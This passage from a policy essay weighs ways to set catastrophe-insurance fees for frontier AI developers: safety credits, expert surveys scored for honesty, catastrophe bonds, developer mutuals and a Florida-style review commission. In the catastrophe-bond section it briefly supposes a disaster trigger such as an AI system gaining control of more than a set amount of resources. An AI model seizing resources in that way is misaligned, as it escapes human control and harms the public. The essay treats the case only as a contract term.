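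The credits should depend on how strictly a developer applies its own rules. Allen says insurers already price buildings this way, by grading how rigorously each community enforces its building code. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against leaving the checking to verifiers whom developers pay, because they lose no money if they are too lenient. It recommends insurers instead, because they would pay for the harm. A private insurer that covers the losses below the backstop would have this reason to check strictly for ordinary accident risks, but less reason to do so for catastrophes so large that the government pays for most of the damage.

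### Guessing validity without losses

Nobody can calculate a safety score's correlation with catastrophes that haven't happened, so the regulator has to estimate the score's validity indirectly. The agreement between two independent assessors sets an upper limit on that validity. The regulator can also compare the score with other measures of safety. The engineering ratings of America's nuclear insurers correlate with reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with an industry institute's safety index, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The institute usually keeps that index private, so the insurers probably weren't copying it. This agreement is encouraging, but all three groups may be noticing the same signs of good management and missing the same dangers.

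A regulator could also estimate the score's validity in two steps. It could first measure how well developers' scores predict the serious near misses that outsiders later find in the developers' records, and then ask experts how closely near misses correlate with catastrophes. If the first correlation is 0.6, the second is 0.5, and the score is related to catastrophes only through near misses, the validity is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

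Developer B's lawyers would attack the second number because nobody has observed it. If their expert persuades the court that 0.1 is more realistic, the validity falls to 0.06 and the justified discount to 2.4 percent, which would make a 12 percent discount worse than a flat rate. They could also attack the 40 percent spread, which is another guess. If the spread is really 20 percent, the justified discount is 6 percent, and the regulator's 12 percent discount is no better than a flat rate. The nearest benchmark from practice is the accuracy ratio of 0.35 that the FDIC's substitute for failures achieved before the 2008 crisis, but an accuracy ratio isn't a correlation, and the FDIC had banks' past failures to guide it.

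The credits would probably also become less valid measures of risk once the regulator published them. If every developer buys the same certificates, their scores will converge even if their risks still differ. The regulator would need to retire credits that everyone has earned or make them conditions for cover.

### Paying experts to be honest

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes to base fees on a yearly survey of experts, including the developers that pay the fees. To encourage honest answers, he would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted:

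information score = natural logarithm of (share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 100 experts are asked whether a certain kind of model has more than a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and 30 answer yes and 70 answer no. Those who say yes each predict that 35 percent will say yes, while those who say no each predict 16 percent. The method uses geometric averages of the predictions, which are about 20 percent for yes and 78 percent for no.

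| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Information score | Score for prediction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 30% | 20% | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| No | 70% | 78% | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

The second score penalizes inaccurate predictions. If each expert gets a $5,000 fee plus $10,000 per point, those who said yes receive about $8,900 and those who said no receive about $3,300. The experts who said yes were in the minority, but they earn more because their answer was more common than the group expected.

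Experts don't know in advance which answer will earn the most. But people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, as the two predictions of 35 and 16 percent illustrate. An expert who privately believes yes therefore expects yes to be more common than the others predict, and expects to earn the most by answering yes. Prelec proved that each person does best by answering honestly if the group is large enough and the others are honest too.

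Developers have much more money at stake in their fees than in the payments. Suppose B's $60 million fee is proportional to the average of 41 risk estimates, including B's own, and that all 41 would be equal if reported honestly. If B alone reports zero, the average falls by a 41st and B saves about $1.5 million. The gap between the two payments in the example is only about $5,500, so the regulator might have to multiply the payments by more than 250 to get B to report honestly.

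Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when the regulator calculates that developer's own fee, so that its estimate affects only its rivals' fees. Developers would still all gain if they agreed to report low risks, but Trout expects each to break such a deal, since higher estimates raise its competitors' costs. The same motive could lead a developer to exaggerate the risks. He therefore proposes drawing the vast majority of respondents from independent experts, fining developers for collusion, rewarding whistleblowers, and banning developers from surveying experts shortly before the official survey. Finding enough independent experts may be difficult. Trout has since written that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry.

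The method can't correct a mistake that the experts share. It rewards them for reporting what they believe, and nothing that happens during the survey period reveals who was right. In 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025, and they were presumably sincere. Trout cites studies that support the scoring method but says it needs more tests, and in 2025 he wrote that making such mechanisms viable for premiums would still take considerable work.

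A survey lets developers reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself. But a fee based on the average estimate would be harder to defend in court, because an average doesn't include reasons. If B asked why its fee was twice A's, "the experts thought so" would be a poor answer. The regulator could ask respondents to explain their estimates and use the survey as one piece of evidence for its own decision.

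### Letting developers choose their cover

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described how customers can reveal their risk by choosing between full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Safe customers choose partial cover. They would prefer full cover at a price that was fair for their risk, but any insurer that offered it would attract risky customers too.

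The earlier offer of $15 million off the premium for bearing an extra $1 billion of a catastrophe's cost works in this way only if the government can collect more than $750 million of that extra cost. If lawsuits and lost sales left only $500 million to collect, a developer with a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe would expect to pay just $10 million, so it would take the discount meant for one with a 1 percent chance.

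Another difficulty is that developers required to set the money aside in advance would want a discount that covers the cost of doing so. If keeping capital ready costs 5 percent a year, as in the first example of an insurer's costs, setting aside $1 billion costs $50 million a year. The safer developer would then want a discount of at least $60 million and the riskier one at least $70 million. A $65 million discount would still separate them, but the government would give up $65 million a year to avoid an expected cost of $10 million.

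A company like Google could bear $1 billion without setting anything aside, so in practice the menu might sort developers by wealth instead of safety. It would also reward large companies for keeping more of their own risk. Trout wants to prevent that by barring captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company), because a captive would do little to correct its parent's overconfidence. The menu's main legal advantage is that the regulator makes every developer the same offer and doesn't rank them. A small developer could still argue that only its richest rivals can afford the discount.

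### Prices from catastrophe bonds

Investors with money at stake might estimate risk better than officials do. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected a serious accident. The result was about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers add a margin for ambiguity, so caution may explain some of their accuracy. Their estimate was also of the level of risk, not of which plants were riskier.

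A catastrophe bond would let investors price the risk of AI disasters. Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that a developer pay investors a yearly coupon while a separate company holds their money in safe assets. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back.

They assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a higher coupon, of 10 to 14 percent, because investors charge extra for new and poorly understood risks. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The whole catastrophe bond market had $67.6 billion outstanding in late November 2026, according to Artemis, a news service that follows it. That is less than the $100 billion of direct damage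 in the catastrophe that Trout and colleagues describe.

A coupon alone doesn't show how likely investors think a disaster is. They might demand 12 percent because they expect to lose 2 percent and want six times that, or because they expect to lose 4 percent and want three times that. Investors in the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States, which Artemis reported on in 2026, accepted 6 percent for an expected loss of 2.16 percent, or 2.8 times the expected loss. But they had a commercial terrorism model to start from, so the price partly reflected its estimates. Investors in AI bonds would also want a higher coupon because a disaster would probably make AI companies' shares fall sharply at the same time.

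The difference between two developers' coupons could be more useful to a regulator. If A's bond pays 10 percent and B's pays 14 percent on identical terms, investors may think B is about 1.4 times as risky, or they may just find B harder to judge. Reti and Weil's design would weaken this signal because it would base part of each developer's coupon on an index of its safety practices. A regulator that used those coupons to rank developers would mostly be ranking them by the index. It could learn more from later trading, since investors who thought the index rated B too highly would pay less for B's bond.

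The bond's terms also have to define exactly what counts as a disaster and how to decide which developer is responsible. One reader asked what would happen if several companies' systems caused a disaster together. Payment could depend on a court ruling, which is slow, or on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. It could also depend on the industry's total losses, which avoids arguments about blame, but then every developer's bond carries the same risk, so the prices don't show which developers are safer. And a bond that pays the first $500 million of damage gives only indirect evidence about losses above $15 billion, where the backstop in the earlier example begins.

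Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators assumed. But a sale could also fail for reasons unrelated to the danger. For example, no company had issued a standard cyber catastrophe bond in 2026 by September, which Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes to conditions in the wider insurance market. A regulator could cite bond prices as supporting evidence for a rate, but a developer could reasonably object to a surcharge that depended on a few trades in a small market.

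### Developers insuring one another

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would require the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual. If they didn't, he would have the government threaten to make insurers form a pool and cover the developers, probably at higher prices.

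The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures plants against damage to their own property. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), it provides essentially all such cover for American nuclear utilities. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) charged the operator of one Texas plant $4.785 million for the year, and allowed the mutual to demand up to $47.85 million more, ten times the premium, if premiums weren't enough.

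Suppose six AI developers each paid $60 million on similar terms and could each owe another $600 million. If one of them, B, has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a loss large enough to require the full $600 million from each developer, each of its five rivals expects to pay $6 million a year because of B. Halving B's risk would save the rivals a total of $15 million a year, so they would have a good reason to inspect B and share a safeguard with it.

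Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, describes a mutual that enforces standards, has members review one another's incidents and pools their safety research. Its members would know far more about frontier models than a regulator does, but they might agree to be lenient with one another or use a bad rating to slow a competitor. The example of nuclear plants is only partly reassuring, because they mostly don't compete for the same customers. Large American law firms are a better example, because they compete fiercely and many still insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites them to support a plan to make AI companies share liability, which would give those companies a reason to monitor one another. Shipowners have run similar mutuals since the nineteenth century.

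The proposal's supporters also have a commercial interest. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist accept that insurers can't reward good behavior effectively if they can't model a technology's risks. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that is developing standards, audits and risk models to fill that gap. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, whose assessments could affect what developers pay.

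The government could charge a mutual a single premium for the whole industry, $360 million in the example of six developers, and leave the hardest part of the regulator's job, dividing the bill, to the mutual's members. If they had joined voluntarily, a developer unhappy with its share could mainly dispute the contract or complain that its rivals had broken competition law. If the law made them join, the regulator would need to make the final decision on each share, because courts have accepted private bodies in such schemes as advisers to an agency. The regulator would then have to defend the members' ranking as its own.

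### Choosing among the rules

| Rule | How it rewards safety | What the regulator must know | Main legal weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat rate with conditions | Developers must meet the minimum to get cover | Which safeguards are worth their cost | Refusing cover could stop a business |
| Narrow bands with credits | Small discounts for named safeguards | Which safeguards help, and that the score's validity isn't near zero | The validity is a guess |
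| Expert survey | Lower fees if experts see an improvement | Whom to ask | Estimates may come without reasons |
| Menu of cover | Discounts for bearing more of a loss | What it could collect after a catastrophe | Only rich developers may be able to accept |
| Catastrophe bonds | Lower coupons if investors see an improvement | How much of a coupon reflects risk | Prices from a small market |
| Mutual | Rivals that share the losses demand it | Whether members judge one another fairly | Competitors influence a public charge |

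A regulator could combine several of these rules. It could require the safeguards it is confident about, give small credits for others, and use surveys and bond prices mainly to set the industry's total bill, which doesn't require comparing developers. Requirements and credits need the least evidence, because the regulator can defend them largely by explaining how a safeguard works.

### Who checks the method?

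All of these rules require judgment, and the way a regulator reaches a judgment can make it easier to defend. Florida faced a similar problem with hurricanes, because insurers wanted to base rates on complicated, private computer models that gave conflicting results. In 1995 it created a commission to decide which models insurers could use. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) gives the commission 12 seats, for officials, actuaries, a consumer advocate, and academics in fields such as meteorology, statistics and structural engineering. Insurers may not adjust a model that the commission has accepted. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from changing the result for a developer they disliked.

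The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the commission reviews hurricane models. The commission publishes its standards a year before modelers have to apply. Specialists check each application for missing documents, then visit the modeler to examine how the model works. The members vote by roll call on each group of standards, and a modeler that fails can appeal with new information. Outsiders can propose changes to the standards, but they have to supply the exact wording and explain what problem the change solves.

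Modelers can show trade secrets to the commission in a closed meeting, which it must record in full. The commission also avoids demanding public documents from only some modelers, so that none loses a competitive advantage. An AI regulator could examine filters and test results in closed meetings, though B's lawyers might still need to see A's filters and results.

Only some of Florida's standards would transfer to AI. Modelers must show how well their models reproduce the losses from known hurricanes, and AI modelers couldn't do the same for catastrophes that haven't happened. Florida's modelers must also show that their estimates respond logically to changes in risk, and test how sensitive the results are to the inputs. A commission for AI could apply these two standards. It could reject a scoring method that gave a developer a better score for switching off a filter, or one that reversed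 its ranking after a small change in an assumption.

An accepted model's results can still change. In 2025, specialists for the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology found that one modeler's updates had raised the estimated average yearly loss for the state by 20.1 percent. Each approval therefore has an end date. The commission told Moody's in June 2025 that its approval of the company's hurricane models would expire on November 1, 2027.

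Under state law, the commission's findings aren't final agency action and aren't subject to the state's administrative procedure law, so an insurer that wants to challenge them would normally wait until the insurance regulator rules on its rate. Congress could do the same for an AI commission, which would prevent a separate lawsuit over each technical standard. The regulator would still have to explain any rate it based on those standards.

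Florida has also had trouble filling the seats. In November 2025 five of the 12 were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. Members serve without pay, and a team of 11 specialists does most of the detailed checking. An AI commission would have to recruit from a much smaller group, many of whom work for the developers it would judge.

The schedule is too slow for frontier AI. The commission adopted its latest standards in October 2025 and plans to vote on models under those standards between May and July 2027. An AI commission could keep its scoring method fixed for a year so that developers know in advance what will earn a credit. Testers could apply that method to each new AI model within weeks of its release.
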